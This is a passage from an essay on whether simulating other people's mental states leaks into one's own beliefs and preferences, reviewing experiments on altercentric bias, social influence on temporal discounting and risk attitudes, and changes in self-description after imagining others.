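At first sight, altercentric bias seems to be a problem for Goldman. If people understand others through their own mental states, their own perspective comes first, and it is unclear why someone else's would ever take over. Theory-theorists who think that people use the same knowledge to interpret themselves and others can more easily explain influence in both directions. Goldman could say that altercentric bias occurs only when people theorize instead of simulating, but De Vignemont and Mercier find this unsatisfying because he emphasizes the first person so heavily.

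They argue instead that simulation makes the confusion possible because it uses the self. They divide simulation into four steps: choosing the inputs, running one's own mental processes on them offline, arriving at an output, and attributing that output to the other person. The output occurs in the simulator's own mind, so someone who simulates the smurf has their own pretend belief that the ball is behind the screen, and only a mental tag marks it as the smurf's.

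On this account, egocentric errors happen at the first step, when the simulator feeds in their own states and so misunderstands the other person. In an altercentric error, the simulator understands the other person correctly, but the error occurs at a later step. De Vignemont and Mercier describe two ways this could happen. The tag may be missing, so the simulator takes the belief for their own, much as people catch someone's anxiety without noticing where it came from. Or the tag may be in place, but the pretend belief still guides the simulator's action. They compare the second case to a soldier who thinks a night attack is a bad idea but carries it out because his officer thinks otherwise, though the soldier, unlike the simulator, obeys more or less voluntarily.

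The two errors would have different effects on Maya. If her pretend desire for gnocchi lost its tag, she would feel that she wanted gnocchi and would have a copied motive for as long as the feeling lasted. If the desire kept its tag but still guided her action, she might order the gnocchi and wonder why, since she still didn't want it. An observer who recorded only her order couldn't tell which error had occurred.

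De Vignemont and Mercier's answer shows that altercentric bias is compatible with simulation theory, not that simulation causes it. It also creates a problem for them. Egocentric errors seem to be common, so quarantine must fail often, and they reason that altercentric errors should then be common too. Frequent altercentric errors would be dangerous for anyone surrounded by people with mistaken beliefs, and the experiments suggest that these errors are small and hard to produce. However, De Vignemont and Mercier also propose that the two errors arise at different steps. If so, egocentric errors could be common and altercentric errors rare, because a person might be careless about choosing inputs but very good at tracking whose output is whose.

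They also doubt that altercentric errors do much harm. People have ways of guarding against liars, such as judging how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, but the smurf isn't trying to influence anyone, and it is hard to see how somebody could exploit these errors. This is less reassuring for desires, because if other people's desires affected ours in the same way, a car dealer could exploit that just by looking as though he would love to keep the car himself.

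### From false beliefs to borrowed desires

If larger experiments confirmed the centimeter bias in the sandbox task and traced it to simulation, they would support the third premise of the argument for spillover, that quarantine sometimes fails to contain simulated states, but not the fourth, that these states reach people's motives. The participant and the agent in the task both want to find the ball and disagree only about where it is. Someone who searches in the wrong place because of another person's mistake still has the same aim but pursues it slightly less well. People may also simulate beliefs but use theory to work out decisions, as Stich and Nichols once suggested, in which case leaked beliefs would be no evidence about whether desires leak.

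A failure to find any leak would be just as hard to extend to motives. A false belief about a ball conflicts with what the participant has seen, and this conflict may stop it from leaking. Maya's dislike of blue cheese might block Tom's enthusiasm in a similar way, but if she had no opinion about a dish, nothing would conflict with a simulated desire for it. Samuel and colleagues also suggest that people might represent one another's beliefs as beliefs while simulating their feelings and physical points of view. If desires are more like feelings than beliefs, they could leak even if beliefs never do.

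None of these experiments tested whether the influence lasts. They measured it within seconds of the event that caused it, while most participants still knew what they had seen, and no participant came away believing that the ball was in its old place. Maya would show a similar effect if she hesitated briefly over the gnocchi and then ordered the chicken.

The dispute over the dot task suggests how to study motives. For years, a delay of a few dozen milliseconds looked like the effect of another mind, until someone replaced the avatar with an arrow and found a similar delay. An experiment on preferences needs the same kind of comparison, such as a computer that chooses by a fixed formula. People can learn to predict its choices, but it has no desires to simulate. If people's own choices move toward the computer's as much as toward another person's, simulated desires probably aren't the cause.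 A simulation theorist could still object, as Furlanetto and colleagues did about arrows, that people imagine minds in almost anything.

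## When learning another person's preferences shifts one's own

Psychologists have compared a human partner with a computer in studies of one preference, patience with money. Patience is convenient to study because a single number can describe it, so an experimenter can measure how patient someone is, teach them to predict the choices of a more or less patient partner, and then measure their patience again. Patience is also closer to a motive than a belief about a buried ball is, because it affects what people choose for themselves when there is no correct choice.

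### Fifteen pounds now or twenty in a month

Most people would rather have £20 today than £20 next month. The longer they have to wait, the less the money is worth to them now, and researchers often describe this with the formula

V = M / (1 + kD)

M is the amount of money, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed money is worth to the person today. The *discount rate* k measures how fast V falls as the delay grows, so a higher k means less patience.

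Suppose Maya's discount rate is 0.01 per day. To her, £20 in 30 days is worth 20 / (1 + 0.01 × 30), or £15.38 today, so she waits for it rather than taking £15 now. Tom's rate is 0.04. The same £20 is worth only £9.09 to him, so he takes the £15.

Maya now learns to predict Tom's choices, and this moves her rate a fifth of the way toward his. Researchers usually measure such distances on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 0.01 to 0.02 is the same distance as going from 0.02 to 0.04. Her new rate is therefore 0.01 × 4^0.2, or about 0.0132. The delayed £20 is now worth £14.33 to her, so she takes the £15, as Tom would. She is still much more patient than he is, and would turn down an offer of £14 now that he would accept. An experimenter who offered her only £10 or £18 now would see no change in her choices, so researchers try to pick offers close to each participant's tipping point.

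Participants first make a series of these choices for themselves. They then learn to choose for a partner, with feedback after each choice on what the partner preferred, and finally choose for themselves again. In most versions the partner is actually a computer program. The researchers set its discount rate well above or below the participant's, and often add some randomness to its choices.

If Maya's rate changes in this way, she has a copied motive, because she now wants her own money sooner. She has no new wish for Tom to get his sooner, so this isn't concern for him. But she has copied how he weighs money against time, not a desire for a particular thing, such as blue cheese.

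### A partner, a computer and a dot on a graph

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (2015), Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues gave the task to 27 volunteers in London, who believed their partner was playing in a neighboring room. The volunteers first made 100 choices for themselves. They then chose for the partner until they got 85 percent of their last 20 choices right or had made 60 choices in total. In the final 200 trials, they switched between choosing for themselves and choosing for the partner every ten trials.

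The researchers excluded extreme results and people who thought the partner's discount rate was close to their own. The remaining 22 participants' own rates shifted toward the partner's (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift this large about six times in a thousand), but their estimates of the partner's rate did not shift toward their own. In the dot task, by contrast, people's own view interfered with judging the avatar's view more than the reverse. Feedback may explain the difference, because it corrects participants who assume that the partner shares their tastes but not those whose own tastes have changed.

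A simulation theorist can explain the shift as carryover. To predict an impatient partner's choices, participants run their own decision-making as if they were less patient than usual, and some of that impatience remains when they next choose for themselves. But they might also have learned from the partner. If they weren't sure how long £20 is worth waiting for, they could have used the partner's choices as evidence. Or they might have conformed to fit in.

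Garvert and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who knew that they were choosing for a computer. The 23 participants they analyzed shifted at least as reliably (p < 0.001), so a wish for the partner's approval is unlikely to be the cause. Whether the result also counts against simulation depends on what simulation requires, since a computer has no desires. If people can take on a desire only after imagining it as another person's, a computer should have less effect than a human. If they only have to reuse their own decision-making, a computer should work as well. The easiest way to predict a program that favors sooner rewards may be to weigh the money and the delay oneself, but less patiently. Garvert and colleagues prefer this second explanation.

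They also ran a version that didn't require participants to think about how much anyone wanted the money. Participants saw each choice as a dot on a graph, with the delay on the horizontal axis and the ratio of the later amount to the sooner amount on the vertical axis. They learned from feedback to judge which side of an invisible line the dot was on. The line represented a discount rate, k. A person with that rate is indifferent between a sooner amount S and a later amount M, delayed by D, when S = M / (1 + kD). This is equivalent to M / S = 1 + kD, a straight line with slope k. The discount rates of the 25 participants analyzed did not shift (p = 0.55).

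This control resembles the experiment suggested earlier for Maya, with the line in place of a rule about what Tom orders. It makes it unlikely that people in the main task were just repeating practiced responses. But someone who learns the slope of a line learns nothing about what another person prefers, so they have no second opinion to consider. The control therefore doesn't separate leakage from learning. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the researchers tested whether each group's shift differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from each other. If the shifts varied equally in both groups, the difference between the human-partner and dot groups would have a p value of roughly 0.08.

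Later experiments with students at two British universities give another reason to doubt that the partner must seem human for a shift to occur. Only about 40 percent of those who answered a question about it had believed their partners were real people, and they did not shift reliably more than the others. The same researchers tested 12 autistic adults, who learned their partners' preferences about as well as 12 matched students and shifted about as much. Goldman had linked autism to difficulty with simulation, so a simulation theorist might have expected the autistic adults to shift less. But the groups were very small, and explicit feedback may have made the partners easier to understand than people usually are.

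### Whose preferences the brain is tracking

If leakage explains the shift, the brain should use some of the same machinery to value money for oneself and for a partner. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, looked for this overlap in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead along the brain's midline. They screened 87 people and formed ten pairs, each with one patient and one impatient member. The members learned each other's preferences, met, and then took turns in a brain scanner, choosing sometimes for themselves and sometimes for their partner.

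When people chose for themselves, activity in a lower part of this area tracked how much more they valued the option they chose than the one they rejected. A higher part tracked their partner's preference between the same two options, even though it had no bearing on the choice. When people chose for their partner, the lower part tracked the partner's preference and the higher part tracked their own. Which part tracks a preference seems to depend on whether the person is going to act on it or is only modeling it, not on whose preference it is.

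This is better evidence for reuse than the brain network shared by remembering and imagining, because it comes from people making decisions. But a region in a brain scan contains many neurons, so separate groups of cells within it could handle each person's preferences, much as some cells in the monkey amygdala predicted only the partner's choices. The results also show that quarantine worked fairly well, since the lower region followed whichever person's preferences mattered at the time.

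Garvert and colleagues tried to get around this limit in a second experiment by using *repetition suppression*, which means that neurons tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. If activity is weaker when a person values an offer for themselves just after valuing one for a partner, the two valuations probably share neurons.

Participants learned one partner's preferences before entering the scanner and a second partner's while inside it. One partner was more patient than the participant and the other was less patient. In the 27 people scanned, the overlap between their own valuations and the new partner's increased in the medial prefrontal cortex as they learned. It should have shrunk if people gradually build a separate model of a new partner. The overlap with the familiar partner did not change significantly. People whose overlap with the new partner increased most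 also tended to shift their own preferences furthest toward that partner's (r = 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

That correlation has received a lot of weight for a result from 24 people. With a sample this small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.78. The same brain measure was only weakly related to changes in participants' estimates of the familiar partner (r = 0.15), which might suggest that it reflects their own preferences in particular, but the two correlations did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). The overlap could also be a result of the shift. Once Maya's discount rate is closer to Tom's, she values most offers more as he would, whatever caused the change.

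The researchers tried to establish the order of events by estimating how surprising each partner's choice was, meaning how unlikely the participant would have been to make it. Activity linked to this surprise in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards, predicted both the increase in overlap and the shift. A statistical analysis fit a sequence from surprise to overlap to shift. However, the striatum result was not significant after correction for the number of brain locations tested, and correlations can't settle what came first. The researchers found no significant activity for surprise at a partner's choice that differed from the participant's prediction. So the brain activity seems to follow disagreement with the partner more than mistakes about the partner. This pattern would be expected if people treat others' choices as evidence, or want to fit in, at least as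 much as on a leakage account.

In the scanner experiment, participants' estimates of the familiar partner's preferences also moved toward the new partner's. Simply confusing another person's desires with one's own doesn't easily explain this. If Maya mistook Tom's impatience for her own, her choices would change, but she would have no reason to think that a third friend had become less patient. Garvert and colleagues think the brain represents value independently of the person, so learning about one person changes the values used for everyone. But Maya might also have concluded from Tom's choices that people in general are less patient than she had thought.

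### Other people's choices as evidence

In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) developed this alternative into the main rival to leakage (Moutoussis and Dolan had also worked on the 2015 study). They propose that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's tastes as evidence about their own. Maya, for example, doesn't know her discount rate. She may feel more patient on one occasion than another when deciding whether £20 is worth a month's wait. If someone fairly similar to her wouldn't wait, she may take that as evidence that she shouldn't either.

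Bayes's rule then determines how far she should move. If we write her uncertainty about her own rate as u, the amount by which people like her and Tom typically differ from their group's average as s, and her remaining uncertainty about Tom's rate as e, all on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of the gap she should close is

u² / (u² + 2s² + e²)

The 2 is there because both Maya and Tom may differ from the average. The same information about Tom can change one person's mind and barely affect another's, depending on u. Suppose s is 1 and Maya knows Tom's rate almost perfectly, so e is close to 0. If u is 0.7, she should move about a fifth of the way toward him, as in the £15 example. If u is 1.4, she should move about halfway, and if u is 0.35, only about 6 percent of the way.

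The researchers tested this with 738 people aged 14 to 24, each of whom had a simulated partner whose discount rate was about ten times higher or lower than theirs. Participants knew that the experimenters would pay out one of their own choices and that there was no right or wrong answer. Most participants' discount rates shifted toward their partner's without passing it. People whose choices suggested more uncertainty about their own tastes shifted further (a correlation of 0.61 after allowing for differences in s). Older participants shifted slightly less, apparently because they were more certain. According to *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, uncertainty also explains changes in how susceptible people are to their peers during adolescence.

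The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Moutoussis and colleagues fitted their model to all of a person's choices at once, including those made after learning about the partner, and the model already assumes that uncertain people move more. They also acknowledge that they had little independent evidence about s. Some of the shift may be a statistical artifact, because chance errors in a first measurement tend not to recur in the second, so extreme scores move back toward the average. For about two-thirds of partners, moving toward the average also meant moving toward the partner, so this drift could look like influence. It would be largest in people who chose erratically. But it can't explain the whole effect, because people also moved toward partners who were on the other side of them from the average.

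Even a clean correlation wouldn't decide between learning and leakage. If Maya's patience isn't firmly settled, borrowed impatience might also dislodge it more easily.

The two accounts' predictions differ more clearly when the partner is a computer. A program's discount rate is poor evidence about human tastes, so the learning account predicts a very large s and a shift close to zero, but Garvert and colleagues found a clear shift. Defenders of the learning account could reply that participants assumed somebody had programmed the computer to choose sensibly. A longer experiment would be a better test because, as with Tom's dinner orders, the partner's choices would eventually teach participants nothing new. Learning would then stop shifting their preferences, but leakage might continue to do so.

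### What brain damage does to the shift

If the shift depends on value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, damage to that area might reduce it. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, tested 33 people with such damage, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with none. Each participant learned the preferences of two partners, one more impulsive than the participant and one more patient.

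Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex made people shift further toward the impulsive partner's preferences than healthy people did (p = 0.007), but not further toward the patient partner's. They also shifted more overall than people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The researchers traced the greater influence of impulsive partners to an area in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Its center is about half a centimeter from where Nicolle and colleagues had found the partner's preferences represented while people chose for themselves.

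Su and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex may help people distinguish their own states from other people's. If they are right, the damage weakened quarantine, and the study is some of the best evidence that leakage contributes to the shift. The results are harder to explain by people's uncertainty about their own preferences. If uncertainty were the cause, people with damage elsewhere should have shifted the most, because they were the least sure of their preferences, but they shifted less than people with medial prefrontal damage. Adjusting for uncertainty also did not remove the difference between people with medial prefrontal damage and healthy people in how they responded to the two partners.

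There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The map of the damage was based on only 26 people, and Su and colleagues suggest that the injury may distort the surprise signals from which people learn. A general failure of quarantine should also have shifted participants toward patient partners as easily as toward impulsive ones. (According to *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, older adults also shifted further toward impulsive partners than young adults did, although there was no credible difference in the groups' initial patience.) Su and colleagues speculate that participants with this damage, who were already more impulsive than healthy people, were implicitly drawn to someone like themselves, though they didn't report feeling more similar to the impulsive partner.

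### Moving toward friends and away from enemies

In *Social Manipulation of Preference in the Human Brain*, Izuma and Adolphs (2013) told participants which goods certain groups preferred. Participants' own preferences moved toward those of a group they liked and away from those of a group they disliked. Neither leakage nor the formula above explains the movement away from the disliked group.

If Maya simulates someone she can't stand and their desire leaks into her own motives, she should want what they want. To shift away from their preferences instead, she has to keep track of whose desire it is. The learning account also has trouble explaining a shift away, because the fraction in the formula is never less than zero. It could explain one only if people took a disliked group's tastes as evidence against an option, as when someone avoids a restaurant because a snobbish colleague recommends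 it. Izuma and Adolphs explain their results by *cognitive balance*, the idea that people find it unpleasant to disagree with those they like or agree with those they dislike.

But their participants were told what the groups preferred and didn't learn to predict anyone. The experiment shows that feelings about other people can push preferences in either direction, but it doesn't show that they did so in the discounting task, where participants had little reason to like or dislike a stranger or a computer. Someone could test this by having people learn the discount rate of a partner who had just cheated them. If their own discount rates still moved toward the cheat's, leakage would be a better explanation than a wish to agree with one's friends.

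Merely seeing other people's choices can also shift one's own. In *Impulsive Social Influence Increases Impulsive Choices on a Temporal Discounting Task*, Gilman, Curran and colleagues (2014) showed 51 young adults choices that their peers had supposedly made between sooner and later payments. The participants chose the sooner payment more often after seeing impulsive choices than after patient ones. As in Seon and Chung's experiment, a wish to fit in could explain this without any simulation.

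### Turning down a bigger share

It is a harder test to see whether people keep a learned preference when acting on it costs them money, because those who only wanted to appear agreeable might then give it up. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject an unfairly small share but seldom reject an unfairly large one.

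In the first experiment, 200 people played for themselves, then decided on behalf of a player called the Teacher, then played for themselves again. Half had a Teacher who wanted to reject unequal splits in either direction, and they became more likely to turn down 70 or 90 cents out of a dollar when they played for themselves. The other half had a Teacher who objected only to being cheated, and they showed no such change. People who adapted more to the Teacher's wishes while deciding on the Teacher's behalf also tended to change more afterward.

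A simulation theorist could say that participants had picked up the Teacher's discomfort at having too much. But they also began to rate these generous offers as less fair, and the Teacher had given fairness ratings along with each answer. So they may have learned a rule about what decent people do and followed it, even at their own expense, without coming to share the Teacher's discomfort.

The second experiment tested whether people had acquired a general dislike of unfair advantage or only a habit of rejecting certain offers. The Teacher now gave feedback on moderately unequal splits but not on the most extreme ones. When deciding for the Teacher, participants generalized to the extreme splits, rejecting more offers of 90 cents. When playing for themselves, they showed only a trend in the same direction (p = 0.060). They had evidently inferred a general preference in the Teacher, but it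 is less clear that they had adopted it themselves. The journal *eLife* called the evidence in this first version of the paper "incomplete" and criticized its statistics, modeling and interpretation.

### Catching caution

In 2016, Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues reported that people's attitudes to risk also shift when they learn about someone else's. A year earlier, Chung and colleagues had suggested that another person's choice makes the chosen option more attractive. If so, knowing what someone picked from a particular pair of options should influence a person's choice between them, but not how that person feels about gambles in general. Suzuki's team instead argued that people's own preferences change, through a kind of learning they may not be aware of. The review *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* describes similar shifts in people's moral choices after they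 had to predict someone else's.

Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, had 40 people choose between a sure amount and a gamble before and after watching two other players and predicting their choices. One player took the gamble about a quarter of the time and the other about three-quarters. Participants' choices shifted toward those of both players, but the cautious player had more influence once the researchers adjusted for how far each participant's initial choices were from each player's. They found the same pattern in a preregistered replication with 61 new people.

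A separate experiment with 56 people tested attitudes to ambiguity by hiding part of the odds behind a gray mask. Participants again moved toward the people they watched, but this time not reliably further toward the cautious one, and a replication with 62 people gave the same result. How much a person's attitude to ambiguity changed was unrelated to how much their attitude to risk changed. If a general wish to be like the other player were the main cause, one might expect people who changed a lot on one to change a lot on the other.

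In the repetitions, Pan and colleagues also checked whether participants had lost track of whose choices they were making. At the end of each short block, participants had to say whether they had been choosing for themselves, observing or predicting, and they were right more than 99 percent of the time. This rules out the crudest confusion between self and other, but not the missing tag that De Vignemont and Mercier describe, because Maya could know that she is choosing for herself and still use an attitude to risk that she picked up from Tom.

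Leakage alone does not explain why cautious preferences have a stronger pull than bold ones. People looking for evidence might think that cautious people know what they are doing, and people who want to look respectable might prefer to resemble them. The discounting studies contain a similar puzzle. Moutoussis and colleagues found a slight drift toward patience that they couldn't explain. The students at the two British universities moved more reliably toward patient partners than impulsive ones, whereas people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps leakage pulls people in both directions, and their views about what is sensible strengthen or weaken that pull.

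Neither Pan and colleagues nor Su and colleagues found that people who predicted others more accurately shifted their own preferences further toward theirs. These results don't fit well with the idea that more accurate simulation changes one's own preferences more, but most participants learned to predict well, so such a difference would have been hard to detect.

### How long the shifts last

In Garvert and colleagues' first experiment and in Moutoussis and colleagues' study, the researchers measured participants' own discount rates while the participants were still choosing for the partner every few minutes. Maya would have had to imagine Tom's impatience again before it had much time to fade. Su and colleagues had people make 50 uninterrupted choices for themselves after each partner, so the influence can last at least a little longer. All of these measurements came from the same session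 as the learning.

The shifts also seem easy to reverse. In Garvert and colleagues' scanning experiment, participants' discount rates moved toward the first partner's during training. Participants then learned about a second partner, whose discount rate was on the other side of their original one, and their rates moved back in that direction. A person who meets a patient colleague in the morning and an impatient one in the afternoon might end the day about where they started.

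Researchers usually treat a person's discount rate as a stable trait. Such stability would be surprising if every prediction about someone else permanently shifted the predictor's own rate, since people predict others all day. The shifts might cancel out for a person who deals with many different people, but they would be less likely to for someone who spent years with one very impatient spouse.

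The best evidence for a lasting change comes from Izuma and Adolphs, who found that activity in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex was associated with people's movement toward the liked group's preferences and away from the disliked group's even several months later. This suggests that a single encounter with other people's tastes can have long-lasting effects. But participants in this experiment were told the groups' preferences, and some moved away from the preferences they had learned, whereas leakage would have moved them closer.

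## When imagining another person changes one's self-description

After a month of imagining how much Omar enjoys chocolate, Nora might describe herself as someone who likes it and still not want any. In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (2019), Meyer, Zhao and Tamir reported eight studies in which people described their own memories or traits, imagined somebody else in the same terms, and then described themselves again. Their second descriptions were closer to how they had imagined the other person.

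### Good news for a friend

In Study 1, 185 adults recalled 42 events from their own lives, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant, such as a time they received good news. They rated how each event had felt by clicking on a scale without numbers, so they couldn't remember a score and repeat it. They then imagined a friend similar to themselves in 14 of the same situations and the average American in another 14, and rated how that person would feel in each. They imagined nobody in the remaining 14. Finally, they rated all 42 of their own memories again.

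The researchers measured the distance between participants' ratings of their own memories and their ratings for the other person. For example, if a participant rated her own good news at 80 and her friend's at 70, then later rated her own at 77, the distance would fall from 10 to 7. On average, the distance to the friend fell from 11.3 points to 9.3, and the distance to the average American from 22.9 to 22.0.

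The overall change was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Its effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.21, where 0.14 conventionally counts as large. But in this kind of design, the measure depends on how consistently people shift as well as how far, so a shift of a point or two can produce a high value. Memories that participants had paired with the friend changed by an average of 4.0 points, in either direction, compared with 3.0 for memories paired with nobody and 2.9 for those paired with the average American.

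Another 180 people rated their own personality traits, then those of a friend and of Walter Cronkite, a former television news anchor. Their self-ratings also moved toward both, and further toward the friend (partial eta squared 0.24 for the overall change). In a third study, 201 people rated physical traits, such as cleanliness and symmetry, in themselves, a friend and the Empire State Building. Their self-ratings moved about two points closer to the friend and one point closer to the building.

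A building has no feelings or desires to simulate. Meyer and colleagues suggest that participants used themselves as a reference point even for a skyscraper because they had just been thinking about themselves. That may be right, but the skyscraper result, like the arrow result in the dot task, is a reason to look for simpler explanations.

### Simpler explanations

One possible explanation is anchoring, which may also have affected the prices in the mug study. A participant who has just rated a friend at 70 might rate herself near 70 too. To test this, Meyer and colleagues had 168 people imagine a stranger in 28 situations. In half of them, participants judged how the stranger would feel. In the other half, they saw what they believed was the stranger's own answer and clicked on it. Participants' self-ratings moved toward the answers they had generated (the distance fell from 10.5 to 8.9)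 but away from the answers they had been given (it rose from 10.5 to 11.5). The difference between the conditions was large (partial eta squared = 0.38).

This is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers made up the stranger's answers by adding to or subtracting from each participant's own first ratings. Suppose a participant first rated a memory at 70 and the stranger's answer was 72. If her second rating drifts at random to 65 or 75, either is further from 72 than her first rating was. Random drift would therefore tend to increase the distance to the supplied answers, and could hide a real anchoring effect. It wouldn't have the same effect on the distance to the answers participants generated, because those weren't constructed from their first ratings.

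Participants might also have changed their minds about the events. Someone who thinks about good news again while imagining her friend may decide it is less exciting than she first thought, so she rates her friend lower, and later herself too. The two ratings come closer together although the friend had no influence on her. This could also explain why people shifted further toward similar friends, since they rely more on their own reactions when judging someone like themselves. In the experiments on patience, the researchers chose how patient the partner was, so they could tell who had moved toward whom. A comparable test would be to tell some participants that a stranger is thick-skinned and others that the same stranger is sensitive, then see whether the two groups' self-ratings moved apart.

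Participants may also guess what a study is about and try to help. In nine studies of how people's views of themselves change after feedback, Brotzeller found that such demand effects mattered under some conditions but didn't explain all of the change.

Meyer and colleagues used a measure that is harder to adjust on purpose. They asked 177 people to write about four of their own memories, such as a time they felt rejected, then about a friend or the average American in similar situations, and then about their own memories again. A computer program used the words in the paragraphs to score how similar they were in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity between participants' paragraphs about themselves and those about other people rose from 0.16 for the first set of memories to 0.18 for the rewritten set (p = 0.003, partial eta squared 0.05). Participants may have absorbed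 something of the other person's experience, or they may have reused phrases they had just written.

A wish for social connection can't easily explain the whole shift in self-description, because people also shifted toward someone they disliked. In the last study, 401 people imagined two acquaintances who were unlike them, one they liked and one they disliked. Their self-descriptions moved 1.7 points toward the person they liked and 0.9 toward the person they disliked. The overall shift was large (partial eta squared 0.33), but the difference between the two acquaintances was small (0.02). Cognitive balance doesn't seem to explain the shift either, since it should push people away from those they dislike. But participants also felt much more similar to the person they liked, so the study can't separate liking from similarity.

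### How a memory might absorb someone else

Meyer and colleagues explain the shift as a change in memory. Suppose a woman wants to know how her friend Claire feels after a romantic rejection.

1. She recalls being rejected herself, and how embarrassed she was.
2. With this memory in mind, she considers what Claire is like, and remembers that Claire is fairly thick-skinned.
3. Recalling a memory can make it easier to alter, so some of Claire's toughness gets mixed into it.
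4. The next time she thinks about her own rejection, she remembers being less embarrassed.

The third step resembles the *misinformation effect*. In a classic experiment, people watch a film of a car running a red light and later hear someone mention a yellow light. Many then remember seeing a yellow light.

No step in this sequence requires the woman to make a decision, even in pretense. The sequence changes her belief about herself, whereas a leak would leave her with some of a pretend desire. The sequence might not even count as simulation in Goldman's sense. Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2022), in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, define simulation as using knowledge of oneself to think about someone else. A woman who remembers her own embarrassment and concludes that Claire is probably embarrassed too may just be reasoning from one belief to another,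 and a theory-theorist can accept that people do this.

The two explanations make different predictions about new experiences. If Maya has never tasted durian, she has no memory of eating it to alter, but a leaked desire could still make her want some. The explanations may also differ on timing, because a pretend desire might fade within minutes, whereas an altered memory should still be there the next day.

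Self-knowledge may not change so easily, because people know themselves well and find it harder to unlearn associations with themselves than with their friends. Elder (2023) found that people's responses to social feedback were more constrained when the feedback concerned traits on which many of their other beliefs about themselves depend. If imagining others works similarly, it might alter someone's memory of a party more readily than their view of themselves as honest.

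Meyer and colleagues could not observe whether participants recalled anything about themselves while imagining others. *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) tested this step indirectly in four studies. Self-descriptions changed more after people imagined someone similar to themselves, which should bring more self-knowledge to mind. They changed less in older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine others.

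This supports the memory explanation, though "requires" in the title is stronger than the evidence. Similarity and age can affect people's ratings in other ways. For example, older adults may just have firmer opinions of themselves. But in the experiments on patience, older adults shifted further than young adults toward impulsive partners. The tasks were very different, but if the age difference is real in both, changes in self-description and changes in choices probably have at least partly different causes.

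### Two days later, and in Spanish

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the changes last by repeating Study 1 with a delay of about 24 hours before the final ratings. Among the 136 people who came back, the average distance to the people they had imagined was 0.7 points smaller than at the start (p = 0.019, partial eta squared 0.04). The researchers report a similar result for another 256 people (0.05), but in the averages they print, the distance grows from 11.6 to 12.3. The labels may have been switched, but the article doesn't include enough information to confirm this.

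Rubin-McGregor and colleagues ran the procedure again with new participants and three different delays:

| Delay before the final ratings | People | Fall in distance | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1.72 points | 0.275 |
| 24 hours | 152 | 0.65 points | 0.063 |
| 48 hours | 373 | 0.30 points | 0.011 |

The result after 48 hours only just reached significance (p = 0.038) and was not significant for the friend or the average American separately. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues conclude that imagining someone can produce durable changes in memory, though more than four-fifths of the effect disappeared within two days. Misinformation effects can last for months or even grow, so they suggest that memories about oneself may need repeated reinforcement before they change for good.

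They also tested how far the changes spread from one trait to another. For example, participants rated how kind they were, then how compassionate a friend was, and then their own kindness again. Their self-ratings moved 1.5 points toward the friend's, about as far as when they had rated the friend on the same word. In another study, of 199 people, related words such as "funny" and "witty" produced a similar shift, but rating how clean-shaven a friend was had no effect on how funny people considered themselves. This makes it unlikely that participants were just using the scale differently the second time. Finally, 172 people fluent in English and Spanish rated themselves in one language and, for half the traits, their friend in the other. Their self-ratings moved 2.4 points closer to the friend's on the translated traits and 2.1 on the rest.

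Participants in these studies can't just have been repeating their response to a particular word. But someone who had changed her mind about what counts as funny would show the same pattern. The researchers measured the trait changes only in the same session, so all the evidence for lasting change comes from memories of events.

Rubin-McGregor and colleagues' first study replicates the basic effect, but two of the researchers, Tamir and Zhao, had also worked on the original. Tamir is an author of the 2024 paper too, and no unconnected group appears to have published a replication.

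### Losing track of whose reaction it is

Smith and Mackie (2016), in *Representation and Incorporation of Close Others' Responses*, propose a more direct way for imagined reactions to influence one's own. They argue that people represent others' reactions, often without meaning to, in much the same format as their own. When Maya imagines Tom enjoying the gnocchi, her mind links gnocchi with something good, much as it would if she liked it herself. Her mind may also tag the reaction as Tom's, but checking the tag takes effort. The link is still active when the waiter asks what she would like, and it makes her answer more favorable to the gnocchi.

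Smith and Mackie describe the mind as a network of thoughts and feelings, some of which support each other while others conflict. Activation spreads in both directions until the network settles into the most consistent pattern. If Maya imagines Tom's enjoyment and then considers her own order, his enjoyment should weaken her dislike. If she thinks about her own dislike and then predicts his order, her dislike should make her expect less enthusiasm from him. The same process could therefore produce both altercentric and egocentric bias.

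This goes further than ordinary priming because Maya builds a new representation from what she knows about Tom. Unlike the memory explanation, the model covers emotions and actions as well as beliefs, but it doesn't imply that any of the effects will last.

The model predicts more influence from people who feel close, because their reactions are harder to keep separate from one's own. For example, when people describe their own personalities, they are slower and make more mistakes about traits they don't share with someone close to them. The influence should also be stronger when people answer quickly, and just as strong when nobody is watching.

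Smith and Mackie's evidence that people automatically represent others' reactions includes the smurf and dot tasks, though shifts of attention may explain much of the dot task's results. They also cite a 2008 study, closer to everyday life, in which John Jost and colleagues asked people whose parents disagreed about politics to recall an interaction with one parent. Participants then reported political views closer to that parent's, even if the memory was unpleasant. They may have imagined the parent's opinion and partly adopted it, but thinking about the parent could also have reminded them of the parent's arguments. Smith and Mackie acknowledge that most of the studies they review weren't designed to test the process they propose.

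### From a rating to an appetite

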